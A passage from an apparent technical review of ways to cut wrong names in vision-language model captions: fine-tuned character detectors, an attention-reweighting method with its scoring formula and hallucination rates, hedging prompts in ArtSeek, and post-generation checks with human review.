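The 300 frames were not among the labelled ones, but many were probably almost identical to a training frame, since the team sampled the film four times a second. The results therefore don't show whether the detector would recognise the same characters in a sequel or a comic.

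Fine-tuning the two smaller detectors took only minutes on eight H100 graphics cards. Most of the work is probably labelling, which someone has to repeat for each new cast. The stored pictures that Gui and colleagues used may be easier to prepare. Neither method can name a character outside its list, but *VIVECaption* tells the captioning model to write "Unknown Character" when it is unsure.

### Changing how the model uses the image

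Sometimes a model has learned the right name but writes another one. *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* tries to prevent this by changing the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each image patch and earlier word contributes to the next word. The paper reports that false statements were more common when the relevant patches received little attention, and that this attention tended to fall as the answer grew longer.

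The method finds relevant patches by looking for those that get a lot of attention only in certain layers of the network. Boosting the patches with the most attention would not work well, because some irrelevant background patches get a lot of it in almost every layer.

The model first generates ten tokens. In each layer l, the method gives a patch the value A(l) = 1 if it received more than five times the average attention, and 0 otherwise. It then counts how often the patch changes from 0 to 1 between one layer and the next:

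S = Σ max(A(l + 1) − A(l), 0)

For example, a background patch with the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 over six layers never changes from 0 to 1, so its score is 0. A patch showing a boy's glasses, with the values 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, changes from 0 to 1 twice, so its score is 2.

The method rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the attention to each patch by e^(αS), where S is the patch's rescaled score and α is usually 5. At that value, the highest-scoring patch gets about 148 times its original weight before the method rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The method applies this boost in the half of the network's attention units that respond most to the selected patches. It also gives more weight to earlier words that drew heavily on those patches.

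In tests on everyday photographs, this reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 20.8% to 17.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 54.1% to 50.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 26.2% to 17.6% for GLM-4.1V-9B. The captions also became slightly shorter, which may explain a small part of the improvement.

None of the tests has a separate score for names, but the researchers give two examples of corrected names. One is for the picture of Conan Edogawa, whom Qwen2-VL-7B had misnamed as Monkey D. Luffy. In the other, LLaVA-NeXT-7B at first identified a view of Diamond Head, a volcanic crater in Hawaii, as the Na Pali Coast, which is on a different island.

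Both models must already have learned the right names. Changing the attention affects how strongly each part of the image influences the answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights, which hold the links between images and names. Suppose a game introduces a white-haired character after a model was trained. More attention to her hair may improve the description, but it can't supply her name. It might even make the model more likely to give the name of a more famous white-haired character.

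The method is therefore most promising for pictures that a model already names correctly some of the time, which Min and colleagues found to be common with Qwen3.5-9B. It might reduce invented names in these cases, but no step makes a model more likely to include a name it would otherwise omit.

The method needs no extra training, and it hardly changed the running time in a test with LLaVA-1.5-7B. But it requires access to the model's internal attention, so users can't apply it to a closed model.

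### Hedging and general words

If a name is still doubtful, the prompt can instruct the model to mark it as uncertain. ArtSeek's prompt requires wording such as "might be" when the model mentions the artist from the artwork card. This is sensible because the classifier picks the right artist from its full list of 2,501 only 29.6% of the time. But the rule also applies to a Renoir that the classifier identified correctly with 99% confidence, so readers can't tell which names are likely to be right.

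Hedging can also make a right answer less useful. In ArtSeek's evaluation, three people rated descriptions of 14 paintings for correctness from 0 to 6. For Annibale Carracci's *Christ in Glory with Saints and Odoardo Farnese*, Qwen alone correctly named Christ and scored 4.00. ArtSeek wrote that the central figure "could be Christ or another divine being" and scored 1.67. GPT-5.5 tentatively but wrongly identified the scene as a glory of Saint Cecilia and scored 2.67. The score also covers the painting's period and school, so the names alone may not explain the difference.

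This was ArtSeek's worst result relative to Qwen. Over all 14 paintings, ArtSeek averaged 3.71, compared with 3.02 for Qwen alone. The example shows that a model that hedges can leave out a name it could have given correctly, but not that hedging usually lowers the score.

A hedge leaves the wrong name in the caption and helps only if the reader takes it seriously. Prompting the model to instead leave out any name it is unsure of is easy, but it would probably remove few wrong names from models as overconfident as Qwen3-VL-235B. A separate classifier's confidence may not help much either. When ArtSeek's developers hid the predicted artist if the classifier's confidence was below 60%, the average score on ArtPedia-VQA changed by less than 0.04 points.

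A fixed rule could keep the artist's name and replace every title with a description, regardless of the model's confidence. In the captions that Fanelli and colleagues studied, this would remove about 72 wrong titles for every 28 right ones. For Manet's *Luncheon on the Grass*, "a painting by Manet of a picnic" is less informative than the right title but much better than a wrong one, such as *Olympia*. Because the rule also removes right titles, it makes most sense when a model's titles are usually wrong.

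### Checking the finished caption

A check after generation can be more selective. A program could extract each name from the caption and compare it with a catalogue, a cast list or search results, then keep the name, correct it or replace it with a general word. The check would require extra processing for each caption, and any mistake in the record or the search could end up in the corrected caption.

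A checker that receives only the image and the caption, such as VNLI-Critique, is less suitable because it may accept wrong titles that are plausible and does not detect missing ones. To restore an omitted name, the program would have to look up the picture even when the caption contains no name to check.

The automatic filter in *CANVAS* was much simpler and stopped only empty descriptions, so a fluent false one would have passed. Nagarajan suggests that software should send descriptions to a human reviewer if they name a figure or contain no words about layout, such as "left" or "background". The layout rule alone would have selected 125 of the 150 descriptions. Checking only the seven that identified the work or its subject would be quicker, but the reviewer would not see the descriptions that left out the name.
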